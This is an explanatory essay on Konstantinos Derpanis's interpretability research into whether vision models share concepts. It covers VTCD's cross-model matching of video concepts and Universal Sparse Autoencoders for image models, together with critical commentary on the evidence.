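# Konstantinos Derpanis's Work on Concepts Shared Across Vision Models

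## The question of shared concepts and Derpanis's part in it

Computer vision researchers train neural networks on different images or videos and for different tasks. One network learns to name the object in a photograph, another to match pictures with captions, and another to follow an object through a video. An open question is whether these networks still learn the same concepts, so that the pattern that represents a curve, a wheel or a dog's face in one network has a counterpart in the others.

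Konstantinos (Kosta) Derpanis, an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science at York University in Toronto, has co-written two papers on this question. Derpanis's site, *#KostasThoughts*, lists computer vision, deep learning, generative AI and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside trained networks) as main interests. Derpanis's students Matthew Kowal and Harrish Thasarathan led the papers. *Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) introduced Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD), which finds concepts in each video model separately and then matches them. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method of the same name (USAE), which trains one shared set of concepts for several image models at once.

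Derpanis summarised both papers in the abstract of a March 2026 talk, *In Search of Universal Concepts* (2026), on whether neural networks organise visual knowledge around reusable concepts and whether researchers can uncover those concepts systematically. Derpanis states without hedging that many of the mechanisms VTCD finds emerge consistently in video models whether or not their training used human labels, and that USAEs uncover concepts common across architectures, datasets and tasks. Derpanis is more cautious about the general conclusions, describing the video results as "suggesting" universal structures in video representations and writing that the two papers together "suggest" that networks organise visual knowledge around reusable conceptual components. The caution seems justified, since each paper compares a handful of models and the conclusion is about neural networks in general.

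A concept is reusable if one network applies it to many images, and universal if separate networks all have it. A network could therefore have many reusable concepts that no other network shares.

### Activations, representations and concepts

Both papers study vision transformers, networks that cut an image into small square patches and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network computes a list of numbers for each patch, often several hundred long, called the patch's activation. The representation at a layer is the way the activations there encode the inputs. In a photograph of a terrier on a lawn, for example, patches of muzzle might have activations similar to each other and quite different from those of the lawn patches. A concept is a recurring pattern in the activations that some method isolates as one unit. If the same pattern turns up on the faces of terriers,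 hounds and spaniels and rarely anywhere else, a person looking at those patches would call it "dog face".

Thasarathan and colleagues found such a concept, number 5611 in their dictionary, which is active on dogs' faces but not around the eyes. The method returns only an index and a map of where it is active, so the researchers supplied this description themselves after looking at the images. They define concepts broadly, including colours, textures, emotions such as horror and ideas such as holidays. The examples they display are more directly visible: yellow, bolts, thin objects and the open jaws of animals.

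### From single neurons to a dictionary

Reading concepts off single neurons, where a neuron is one position in the list of numbers, is simpler but works only sometimes, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these had some subtle property in common, they generated images that excite the neuron, and got whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no shared feature. Such "polysemantic" neurons make a network hard to follow, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single connection between them stands for 25 possible relations.

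The mixing seems to save space. In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars cleanly, by detecting windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which they call superposition. A space with *n* dimensions can hold only *n* directions at exact right angles but exponentially many at nearly right angles. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can still separate the two signals. Two networks might both represent cars and dogs but distribute them across neurons differently, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison would miss the match.

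A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo the mixing. It scores an activation against a large set of candidate concepts, keeps the *K* largest scores and sets the rest to zero, then rebuilds the activation from the concepts that remain. Thasarathan and colleagues use this form:

Z = TopK(W(A − b)),  Â = ZD

*A* holds the activations, one row per patch. The encoder subtracts an offset *b* from them and multiplies by the weights *W* to get the scores. *Z* holds the scores that are kept, *D* is the dictionary, with one vector per concept, and *Â* is the rebuilt version of *A*. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to minimize the difference between *A* and *Â*. The dictionary has more entries than an activation has numbers, so concepts can outnumber neurons. The limit *K* allows only a few concepts to account for any one patch.

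A toy case with two neurons, three concepts and *K* = 1 shows the effect. Let *b* be zero and let the encoder's weights be the dictionary vectors. One patch, from a dog's face, has the activation (4, 3.5). Another, from the front of a car, has the activation (4, −3).

| Concept | Dictionary vector | Score for the dog patch | Score for the car patch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dog face | (0.8, 0.6) | 5.3 | 1.4 |
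| Car front | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.1 | 5.0 |
| Grass | (0, 1) | 3.5 | −3.0 |

The codes separate dogs from cars, which the first neuron cannot do on its own because its value is 4 in both cases. For the dog patch, the SAE keeps 5.3 and drops the rest, which gives Z = (5.3, 0, 0) and a rebuilt activation of 5.3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4.24, 3.18), close to the original. For the car patch, it keeps 5.0 and rebuilds (4, −3) exactly. Real dictionaries have thousands of entries, and no one labels them beforehand.

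VTCD has no SAE in it. It gets its concepts by clustering, which Thasarathan and colleagues describe as mathematically similar but harder to scale.

### Three claims under the word "universal"

Calling representations universal can mean that models have similar overall geometry, share individual features, or share the circuits that compute with those features. (Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer networks, usually say "feature" for what Derpanis and co-authors call a concept.) Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

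Two models have similar geometry when images that lie close together in one model's activations also lie close together in the other's. For example, images of a terrier and a hound might be close together in both models and far from an image of a truck. Several standard scores measure this similarity as a single number. But rotating all of a model's activations together preserves every distance while changing what each neuron responds to, so two models can have identical geometry without a single matching neuron. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, similarly object that such scores do not identify which features the models share. The Platonic representation hypothesis, that increasingly capable models converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, is essentially a claim about geometry.

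A geometry score can also average over parts of a model that recur widely in other models and parts that hardly recur at all. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) computed how similarly each of 162 vision models represents every pair of 22,248 object photographs, then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. They scored each dimension by how well it recurs in the other models, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect recurrence. The scores ran from almost 0 to 0.54. The typical ceiling, which they estimated by repeating the analysis on the same model, was 0.84. Four models in five had at least one dimension in the top quarter of all scores and at least one in the bottom quarter.

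Sharing features is a more specific claim, that a particular concept in one model has a particular counterpart in another. Dhimoila and colleagues distinguish two versions of this claim, of different strength, which they call translation and concept consistency. Translation succeeds if one model's codes, put through the other model's dictionary, rebuild the other model's activations. Concept consistency requires both models to produce the same code for the same image, entry by entry. The two properties would be equivalent if each model's codes rebuilt its own activations perfectly and no dictionary could build the same activation from two different codes. But SAE dictionaries have more entries than dimensions, so different codes can generally build the same activation. In tests, they found that training for either property did not reliably produce the other.

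A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them. In InceptionV1, for example, the neurons that detect curves take their input from simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. The weights are positive along the path of the curve for detectors with a similar orientation, and negative for those with the opposite orientation. To show that another network shares this circuit, one would have to find both sets of detectors in it and the same arrangement of weights between them.

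The claims about features and circuits go back, in this form, to *Zoom In*, an essay by six researchers then at OpenAI. It makes three "speculative claims" about neural networks, and the last is universality: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." Olah and colleagues called their own evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for the boundary between coarse and fine texture, in four families of image classifier (AlexNet, Inception, VGG and ResNet). They had also seen some low-level features in models trained on photographs of places rather than objects. They thought the hypothesis was probably true but could not say whether these low-level features were typical. They also identified the main problem for later work, which is that two neurons can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing. For example, a detector for fur and a detector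 for dogs' bodies will fire on many of the same images.

Kowal and colleagues ask whether "mechanisms" are universal across video models. The word suggests circuits, but their matching test compares where concepts appear in the videos and does not examine the weights. USAE also works on activations, so both papers mainly address shared features. Elsewhere in the lab's work, part of Kowal's dissertation, *Disentangling Visual Concepts Across Space and Time* (2026), addresses circuits by tracing how concepts pass from layer to layer in image models.

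### Rosetta Neurons

VTCD's direct predecessor, *Rosetta Neurons* (Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2023), searched eight vision models for individual neurons that behave alike. Five of the models analyse images and learned from class labels, captions or images alone. The other three are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which produce images.

A GAN generates 1,600 images, and the analysing models process the same images. Each neuron's responses form a map of where in each image it is active. The method resizes the maps to a common size and computes the correlation between every neuron in the GAN and every neuron in an analysing model, over all images and positions. It keeps a pair only if each neuron is among the other's five nearest matches. When one GAN neuron has such a partner in every analysing model, the set counts as a match, and the last step merges duplicate sets. This typically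 produced about 50 concepts. For ImageNet's "tench" category, which has many photos of anglers holding up a fish, the concepts included the fish and the person's head, hand and shirt, but also contours, shading and skin tone.

The GANs also allowed a test beyond correlation. The authors turned down selected matched neurons and searched for a GAN input that would produce the altered pattern. The resulting images lost the corresponding object, such as the beer in a glass. This ties the neurons to the objects in the GAN, but the evidence for the other models remains correlational. The authors also report an example of the problem that *Zoom In* had described. In one picture of a dog with no tongue showing, matched neurons in two models were both active where the tongue would normally be.

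The method failed on diffusion models, which generate images from noise. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) have since found matches in diffusion models that work in a single step. They also found that, across vision models of roughly 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons rises as the total number of neurons raised to a power between about 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons produce about four times as many matches, so the matched share falls by about 60 percent. Untrained networks produced very few matches and no such trend. They attribute this to superposition, in which a neuron mixes many features. In their account, neurons devoted to one important feature tend to recur in other networks, while neurons that mix many features mix them differently in each.

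If that is right, neuron matching covers a smaller share of a model as models grow. The unmatched neurons might hold shared concepts in a different mixture, or concepts that no other model has, and neuron matching does not show which. Kowal and colleagues had already objected in 2024 that single neurons cannot fully account for a representation spread over many of them. VTCD therefore keeps the idea of searching several models for common units, but its units are concepts, which can span many neurons, and the models work on video.

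### The argument from safety

Interpretability research usually analyzes one model built for one task. Thasarathan and colleagues argue that as capable models multiply, managing their risks becomes unworkable if each network needs its own analysis from scratch. A common basis for describing model internals might make the work tractable, because someone who had worked out what a concept means in one model could look it up in the next. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that if universality turned out to be mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society and hope that those stopped changing every year.

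The saving is real only if the shared concepts include the ones that matter for risk. The USAE experiments don't settle this, because they deal with colours, object parts and scenes in photographs. A dangerous quirk could easily be unique to one model, and a catalogue of concepts shared by all models would then not include it.

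## Matching concepts across video models after the fact

Finding concepts is harder in video than in photographs because something like a rolling ball occupies a region that moves and changes shape from frame to frame. VTCD therefore has to find regions in space and time together before grouping them into concepts.

### Finding and ranking concepts in one model

Kowal and colleagues run 30 randomly chosen videos through a model and record the activations of each attention head at every layer. Attention heads are parallel units within a transformer layer that pass information between patches. For each head, a clustering algorithm called SLIC divides every video into about 12 "tubelets", which are connected regions of patches with similar activations. A tubelet can last for several frames, so it might cover a ball as it rolls. The researchers then average the activations inside each tubelet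 to get one list of numbers.

Earlier methods for images divided the pixels by colour or took random crops. Clustering the activations makes the regions follow what the layer encodes. If a layer responds in the same way to a hand and the cup in it, the two can end up in one tubelet even though their colours differ. Working with whole regions also keeps a concept steady over time. Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained ordinary SAEs on video one patch at a time in *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, and the concepts flickered from frame to frame. The average correlation between consecutive frames was 0.435 for the raw activations of the image model DINOv2 and 0.277 for the SAE's codes.

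The next step groups similar tubelets from different videos. The usual tool, non-negative matrix factorization, approximates a table of data as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries, so it cannot handle the negative values in transformer activations. VTCD uses a convex variant, which accepts negative data because it builds one of the two factors out of weighted averages of the data. If *T* holds the tubelets, one per row, the algorithm looks for non-negative *G* and *C* that minimize

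‖T − TGC‖²

The rows of *C* are the concepts. Each concept has a mask that marks the tubelets belonging to it across all the videos.

One way to rank the concepts is to delete the activations under one concept's mask and measure how much worse the model performs. This works for older convolutional networks, but Kowal and colleagues found that deleting a single concept has little effect in transformers, whose attention heads are partly redundant. If two heads both track the ball and the model needs only one, deleting either concept leaves performance unchanged, so both concepts look unimportant.

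Their alternative, Concept Randomized Importance Sampling (CRIS), deletes a large random set of concepts from all layers and heads at once, and repeats this 4,000 times (8,000 for one of the models). The importance of concept *i* is

sᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ [D(ỹ, y) − D(ŷₖ, y)] · 1[cᵢ ∈ Cₖ]

Here *K* is the number of repetitions, *D* measures performance against the correct answer *y*, *ỹ* is the model's normal output, and *ŷₖ* is its output without the concepts in the random set *Cₖ*. The last factor is 1 if the set includes concept *i* and 0 otherwise. In the ball example, suppose accuracy falls by 60 points only when both ball concepts are missing, and each run deletes each concept with probability one half. Both are missing in a quarter of the runs, so each scores 60/4 = 15. An irrelevant concept is missing along with both of them in an eighth of the runs, so it scores 7.5. The ball concepts therefore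 score higher than an irrelevant one, even though deleting either ball concept alone doesn't lower accuracy.

Kowal and colleagues checked the ranking by deleting concepts from the most important down and measuring how fast performance fell. They summarised each curve as a number, where lower is better. For an action classifier using random crops, replacing one-at-a-time deletion with CRIS to rank concepts improved the score from 0.240 to 0.157, and replacing the crops with the new regions improved it further to 0.094. They also compared some concepts with labels. In TCOW, a model that tracks objects through occlusion, the best concept for containers overlapped with the true containers by 73.8 percent, close to the 78.2 percent that the model itself achieves after supervised training. For the tracked object, the figures were much lower, at 19.2 and 36.8 percent.

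A concept's importance here is always relative to a particular task. Ranking the classifier's heads by importance for six kinds of spilling and removing the lowest third raised its accuracy on those classes from 37.1 to 41.4 percent. A concept that is useless for recognizing spills might be essential for recognizing another action. The matching considers only important concepts, so it also depends on the task.

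### Rosetta concepts and the R-score

*Rosetta Neurons* had matched single neurons by correlating their activity. VTCD instead asks how far the masks of concepts from different models overlap. For four models with masks *B*₁ to *B*₄, the R-score is

R = |B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ B₃ ∩ B₄| / |B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ B₃ ∪ B₄|

that is, the area that all the models mark divided by the area that at least one of them marks. If all four masks share 40 cells of the space-time grid and together cover 200, then R = 40/200 = 0.2. This sounds low, but four-way overlap is a demanding measure. Each model could be marking 80 cells, the 40 common ones and 40 that no other model marks, and the score would still be 0.2. Any two of these masks would have an overlap of 40/120, or 0.33.

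Kowal and colleagues keep only the top 15 percent of each model's concepts by importance and require an R-score above 0.15. To save computation, they start with pairs and drop any concept that has no pair above the threshold, then go on to sets of three and four. This loses no four-way match, because adding a model can only shrink the common area and enlarge the total, so the pairs within a set of four that scores above 0.15 must also score above it.

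They applied this to four models, using videos from Something-Something-v2, about 220,000 clips of people handling objects. The matching covered two action classes, rolling something across a flat surface and dropping something behind something. TCOW needs to know which object to follow, so they marked the most prominent object in the first frame by hand. The table gives each model's training and the layers of four sample matches, as listed on the project page, *VTCD* (2024).

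| Model | Training data | Training task | Layers of two shared position concepts | Layers of two shared tracking concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TCOW | Synthetic videos of moving objects | Follow a marked object through occlusion | 3 and 3 | 9 and 4 |
| VideoMAE, supervised | Something-Something-v2 | Name the action | 3 and 5 | 11 and 8 |
| VideoMAE, self-supervised | Something-Something-v2 | Fill in hidden patches | 3 and 1 | 12 and 10 |
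| InternVideo | 12 million clips and 100 million captioned images | Match videos and images with text | 4 and 7 | 10 and 10 |

The search found 40 four-way matches with an average R-score of 17.1 percent, compared with 0.6 percent across all possible sets of four concepts. Kowal and colleagues take this difference as a sign that the matches are significant.

I'd be wary of that number.

The filter guarantees most of the contrast, because a match had to score above 15 percent to count, so the 40 matches had to average above 15 percent whatever the models had learned. The 0.6 shows that four concepts picked at random rarely overlap, but the search covers so many sets that some could pass by chance. If 100 concepts per model passed the importance filter, there would be 100 million sets of four, and a few dozen might pass this way. A significance test would run the same search where no real match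 is possible and count how many sets pass. For example, it could pair one model's masks for one video with another model's masks for a different video.

### What the models shared, by depth

Kowal and colleagues then inspected the matches by eye, including those between only two or three models. In early layers, they found concepts that mark a fixed part of the frame, a stretch of time, or both. This is the least surprising result, since transformers receive each patch's position along with its content. SLIC also tends to produce compact regions, so even untrained networks might produce some of these matches.

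In the middle layers, all four models had concepts that follow individual objects, but the types of concept are not strictly separated by layer. In the samples on the project page, one of TCOW's tracking concepts is in layer 4, and one of InternVideo's position concepts is in layer 7.

A separate test supports the tracking result for the three models that had no training in outlining objects. Kowal and colleagues used labelled videos from DAVIS'16, a standard benchmark, to pick the heads that best covered the main object. In new videos, they chose the concept that best fitted the object in the first frame and followed it through the later frames. The concept overlapped the true object by 43.1 to 45.8 percent across the three models, and by 66.6 to 68.1 percent after a separate segmentation model sharpened the outlines. This is better evidence than the R-scores because people labelled the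 objects independently of any model.

Hand tracking appeared in every model except TCOW, probably because TCOW's synthetic training videos show objects moving without people. Concepts for events, which depend most on understanding video, appeared in deeper layers and in fewer models. Three models marked a container before an object dropped into it, and two followed an object in the hand until its release. InternVideo was the notable exception, which Kowal and colleagues connect to its training mainly on still images.

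### Limits of the matching

Kowal and colleagues list three limitations. They had to set SLIC's compactness by hand, using 0.01 for TCOW, 0.1 for both VideoMAE models and 0.15 for InternVideo. Compact regions also make it hard to capture concepts that are not in one place, presumably including lighting or camera movement. Finally, the computation needed for matching rises steeply with the number of models. With 100 concepts per model, a fifth model would raise the number of possible sets from 100 million to 10 billion. USAE avoids this search by training one dictionary for all the models.

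The choice of models limits the conclusion further. All four are transformers, so the results cannot show whether video models with other architectures learn the same concepts. Two are versions of VideoMAE trained on the same videos, and the supervised version may have been fine-tuned from the self-supervised one, as is usual. Agreement between these two is therefore weak evidence that the concepts are universal.

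Concepts with overlapping masks may also represent different things. In videos of someone rolling a ball, one model's concept might represent "moving object", another's "round object" and a third's "whatever the hand just released". All three would mark the ball and get a high R-score. Videos with a second, stationary ball could distinguish the first two, but the matching used only two kinds of action. Even if the concepts mean the same thing, the models could compute them differently.

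### The question about intuitive physics

The self-supervised VideoMAE had concepts for containers although nobody had trained it to reason about them. This led Kowal and colleagues to ask whether large-scale training on video could produce intuitive physics, such as the expectation that hidden objects still exist.

In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of videos, one of them physically impossible. They measured a model's "surprise" as the gap between its prediction and what came next. V-JEPA, which predicts the activations for hidden parts of a video rather than their pixels, had higher surprise for the impossible video in 98 percent of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, but in only 66 and 62 percent on two others. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did barely better than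 untrained networks.

Kowal also co-authored *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026). The team trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations, to tell physically possible videos from impossible ones at each layer. In three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy jumped from near chance to roughly 85–95 percent about a third of the way through the network, in what they call the Physics Emergence Zone, then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar transition, but the smaller versions did not reliably show one.

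Besides locating information, Joseph and colleagues blocked attention between nearby moments in this zone. Accuracy on the physics task fell from 78.3 to 51.9 percent, while accuracy at classifying photographs fell only from 33.7 to 30.3 percent. This kind of intervention provides some evidence about the computation, which overlap between masks cannot.

Joseph and colleagues found no compact "physics engine" with reusable variables. The direction of an object's motion was spread over some 40 to 50 dimensions, and changing it required adjusting dozens of them together. The dimensions for direction overlapped with those for physical plausibility no more than random ones would. A search for shared concepts could miss a variable in this form if it looks for one cluster or one dictionary vector per concept. They also compared models by the depth at which probes succeed, but did not match one model's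 representations to another's.

Alam (2026), in *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, later probed a small VideoMAE and got 69.8 percent at layer 0 and 70.1 percent at layer 5, which looks more like a plateau than a sudden emergence. Punzo, Caselli and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?*, found that results depended heavily on the type of probe. On pairs of nearly identical videos, simple linear probes judged both videos correctly in 36 to 50 percent of cases, depending on the model, while probes that could combine information over time did so in 83 to 95 percent. With the latter probes, the original VideoMAE reached 91.9 percent on that benchmark and outscored every version of V-JEPA on another. VideoMAE models therefore seem to contain physical information that the surprise test did not detect, although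 a strong probe may compute some of it, and Punzo and colleagues did not test whether the models use the information.

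## Training one set of concepts for several image models

VTCD finds a separate list of concepts for each model and then searches for matches, whereas USAE uses one list for all the models from the start. Each model still has its own SAE, but the SAEs use the same numbering for concepts and are trained to reconstruct the other models' activations from one model's code.

### The training loop

Thasarathan and colleagues train the models' encoders and dictionaries by repeating five steps:

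1. Pick one of the models, *i*, at random.
2. Encode its activations for a batch of images as Z = Ψᵢ(Aᵢ), where Ψᵢ is that model's encoder.
3. Use this one code to rebuild the activations of every model *j* for the same images, each with its own dictionary: Âⱼ = ZDⱼ.
4. Add up the errors: L = Σⱼ ‖Aⱼ − Âⱼ‖.
5. Adjust model *i*'s encoder and dictionary to reduce L, and leave those of the other models alone.

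The training loop is a compromise between encoding and decoding all the models at every step, which would take too much memory and computation, and training on one random pair at a time, which converged slowly.

A concept in USAE is a position in the shared code, and it has a different vector in each model, with one entry per neuron. Suppose concept 2 is "car front", with the vector (0.8, −0.6) in a model with two neurons and (0.1, 0.7, −0.7) in a model with three. If the first model's encoder produces the code (0, 5, 0) for a patch, the first model's dictionary rebuilds (4, −3) and the second's rebuilds (0.5, 3.5, −3.5). Concept 2 has the same position in the code for both models and, if training goes well, is active on the same patches.

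Because of step 5, each dictionary learns only from its own model's codes. Sharing concepts across models therefore depends on the encoders, which have to produce codes that the other models' dictionaries can use.

Thasarathan and colleagues trained a USAE on activations from the final layers of three image transformers. DINOv2 learned without labels, by matching different crops of the same image and filling in hidden patches. SigLIP learned to match images with captions. The third, which they call ViT, learned to classify photographs using the labels in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories. The shared code has 6,144 concepts, eight times the length of the longest activation. They trained the USAE on ImageNet, after resizing DINOv2's grid of patches to match the other two and putting all the activations on a similar scale. Training took about three days on one graphics card.

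### Rebuilding one model from another's code

They score the rebuilt activations with R², the share of the variation in the original activations that the rebuilt ones capture. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. When each model's activations are rebuilt from its own code, the scores are 0.77 for DINOv2, 0.61 for SigLIP and 0.59 for ViT. Ordinary SAEs, trained on one model each, average 0.8 for DINOv2 and 0.7 for the other two, so sharing concepts lowers the score by about 0.03 for DINOv2 and about 0.1 for SigLIP and ViT.

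The cross-model scores, one for each direction, are 0.25 and 0.30 between SigLIP and ViT, 0.31 and 0.36 between SigLIP and DINOv2, and 0.31 and 0.45 between DINOv2 and ViT. On average, another model's code captures about half as much of the variation as the model's own code does (0.33 against 0.66).

This is good evidence that the models hold some of the same information about a patch. It is weaker evidence that they divide that information into the same concepts, because a linear map directly from one model's activations to another's, without using concepts, would also capture some of the variation. Thasarathan and colleagues report no comparison with such a map. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *SharedSAE* for a dictionary shared across four language models. On average, a linear map captured 61 percent of the variation and the shared code captured 73 percent,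 but the shared code had an advantage because it was rescaled using information from the target model.

The USAE dictionary also carries over to images unlike ImageNet's. On close-ups of textures and photographs of celebrities' faces, R² for reconstructions from a model's own code fell by 0.02 to 0.14, and a concept for animals' lower jaws was also active on human jaws.

### Firing entropy and co-firing

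A concept "fires" on a patch when its value in the code exceeds a threshold. Thasarathan and colleagues use two measures of how widely the models share a concept. The first is firing entropy, which measures how evenly its firings are spread over the models:

FE = −(1 / log M) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

*M* is the number of models and *pᵢ* is the fraction of the concept's firings that come from model *i*. The second is the co-firing proportion, the fraction of one model's firings that fall on patches where all the models fire. Three invented concepts show how the measures can disagree:

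| Firings in models A, B and C | Patches | Firing entropy | Co-firing proportion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 500, 500, 0 | The same for A and B | 0.63 | 0 |
| 500, 500, 500 | Different for each model | 1 | 0 |
| 500, 500, 500 | The same for all | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, two models each have half of the firings, so the sum is log 2 and the entropy is log 2 / log 3, or 0.63. The entropies of the 6,144 concepts have one peak at 1 and another near 0.6, about the value for a concept that two of the three models use equally. Few concepts score below 0.2, a range in which nearly all the firings come from one model.

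Thasarathan and colleagues take the more than 1,000 concepts at the upper peak as confirmation that the concept space is "strongly universal". Entropy alone can't establish that, because a concept could fire equally often on dogs in one model, bottle caps in another and clouds in the third and still get a perfect entropy score (second row of the table).

Co-firing is the better test, and its results are more modest. The 1,000 concepts that contribute most to the rebuilt activations have an average co-firing proportion of 0.312, meaning that when one of them fires in one model, it fires in all three a little less than a third of the time. That is still far more than chance would produce. If a concept fired independently on 1 percent of patches in each model, it would fire in the other two on only 0.01 percent of the patches where it fired in the first. About 100 of the concepts co-fire 50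 to 80 percent of the time, and the proportion declines gradually across the rest. So there seems to be a core of widely shared concepts and a larger number that are partly shared.

The proportion of co-firings is lower for DINOv2 (0.266) than for SigLIP (0.344) and ViT (0.326). Thasarathan and colleagues take this as a sign that SigLIP and ViT have more concepts in common, but I don't think this follows. A concept has the same number of co-firings in every model, and the proportion is that number divided by the concept's total firings in one model. A lower proportion for DINOv2 may therefore only mean that the concept fires more often there. Measuring what SigLIP and ViT share would require counting the patches on which those two fire together.

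### Whether the shared concepts are the important ones

Thasarathan and colleagues measure a concept's importance by its "energy":

Energy(k) = ‖mean(Z_k) · D_k‖²

To compute a concept's energy, the researchers multiply its dictionary vector by its average value in the code and square the length of the result. Energy correlates with the number of co-firings at 0.63 over all concepts and at 0.89 among those with more than 1,000 co-firings. They conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

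Part of this correlation comes from how they measured the two quantities, since a concept that fires often tends to have more energy and more co-firings. Suppose two concepts are equally strong when active and co-fire half of the time, but one fires on 10,000 patches and the other on 1,000. The first has ten times the co-firings and, because of the square, a hundred times the energy, yet the two are equally universal. Correlating energy with the co-firing proportion would be a fairer test.

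Energy also does not directly measure a concept's effect on a model's behaviour, only how much the concept contributes to the rebuilt activations. VTCD tested the effect on behaviour by deleting concepts and measuring how far performance fell. A concept for blue backgrounds could account for a lot of the activations in photographs of birds but have little effect on how the model classifies the bird.

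Evidence from language models suggests that a shared concept can respond to much the same things in two models but affect their outputs differently. Ognev and colleagues had a language model describe 100 of their shared concepts, then tested the descriptions in each of the four models. They scored how well each description fitted the text that activates the concept, and these scores correlated across models at about 0.9. They also scored whether changing the concept had the described effect on the output, and these scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46.

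### Differences between the models

Concepts with low firing entropy may be specific to one model. Thasarathan and colleagues found several such concepts in DINOv2 that relate to depth and perspective. Some respond to lines converging towards a vanishing point, some to scenes tilted left or right, and others to the corners of boxes or the brims of domes. The researchers attribute these concepts to DINOv2's training, which rewards consistent representations of different views of an image.

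The concepts specific to SigLIP combine objects with writing. One fires on star shapes and on all or part of the word "star" on bottle caps and signs. Another fires on musical instruments and printed notes. The USAE received only image activations from SigLIP, so the link to writing presumably comes from SigLIP's training on captions.

These patterns make sense given how the models learned, but a concept that is active in only one model may still exist in the others. The encoder keeps only the largest scores for each patch, so the score for "converging lines" could always fall just below the cutoff in SigLIP. Ognev and colleagues checked for this in their language models by examining the scores before the cutoff for 66 concepts that seemed to belong to one model. Of these, 41 were shared, 24 responded in only one model, and one responded weakly in others.

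Even a concept that fires in all three models can differ between them. For each model, Thasarathan and colleagues generated an image that activates a given concept as strongly as possible. For simple patterns such as curves, the images for DINOv2 had much larger shapes than those for the other models. For a concept that marks brown grass in photographs, some models' images also contained birds.

### Finding shared concepts or creating them

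A USAE gets a lower error if its concepts work for all the models, so some agreement is bound to appear. To test whether the concepts also appear without this pressure, Thasarathan and colleagues trained an ordinary SAE on each model and paired its dictionary vectors one to one with the USAE's vectors for that model. They counted a pair as a match if its cosine similarity was above 0.5, meaning an angle of less than 60 degrees. This standard is fairly lenient, although none of the random baseline vectors met it.

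| Model | USAE concepts with a match | Average similarity, all concepts | Average similarity, top 1,000 co-firing concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SigLIP | 23% | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| DINOv2 | 26% | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| ViT | 38% | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Random vectors | 0% | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Most USAE concepts therefore have no match in the ordinary SAEs. Thasarathan and colleagues take this to mean that joint training finds shared concepts that separate training misses. Training an ordinary SAE doesn't favor shared concepts over ones that only its own model uses, so the SAE might well miss some that all the models have.

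Another interpretation is that joint training creates some of the shared concepts. Suppose one model sorts dogs by breed and another sorts them by pose. An ordinary SAE would find breeds in the first and poses in the second. A USAE has to predict each model's activations from the other's code, so it might learn "dog", which is somewhat useful for predicting both. Each model has a direction for "dog", even if only as an average over breeds or poses, but it may not be a unit that either model uses.

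The low match rates don't show which reading is right, because ordinary SAEs don't agree with each other very well either. Ognev and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features even when they differ only in the random seed that sets their starting point. Ognev and colleagues also matched concepts by activity between one pair of SAEs for the same language model, and the typical correlation between best matches was 0.77. Between SAEs for different models, it was 0.45. The USAE experiment needed a similar baseline, with two ordinary SAEs for DINOv2 trained from different seeds and compared by the same cosine test. If only 30 percent of their concepts matched, USAE's 26 percent would be close to the rate expected from changing the seed alone.

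The better match among the top co-firing concepts is some evidence that these concepts are real, but it could also be an effect of frequency. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that SAEs recover the most common features in their training data first and add rarer ones as they grow. In two text-embedding models, about 70 percent of the features in SAEs with about 4,000 entries had matches in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 entries. If this holds for images, any two SAEs would tend to agree on common concepts, whether or not other models share them.

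A cleaner test uses artificial data in which the true concepts are known. Ognev and colleagues planted 512 concepts in three synthetic models and found that a shared dictionary recovered them just as well as separate SAEs matched afterwards. This shows that a shared dictionary need not lose concepts that the models have in common. But they describe no concepts planted in only one model, so the test does not show whether a shared dictionary would wrongly give such a concept counterparts in the other models. An experiment that planted, say, half of the concepts in only one model could measure how often that happens.

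### Stricter forms of sharing

USAE encourages the models to use the same concepts for the same patch, but Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini (2025) require it in *SPARC*. Their method adds up the scores from all the models, picks the concepts with the largest totals and makes every model use that set. They tested it on DINOv2 and on the image and text halves of CLIP, which, like SigLIP, learned to match images with captions. For each concept, they took the 50 images that activate it most in each model and compared the human labels on those images. The overlap was 0.80 for SPARC and 0.22 for USAE, where 1 means identical sets of labels.

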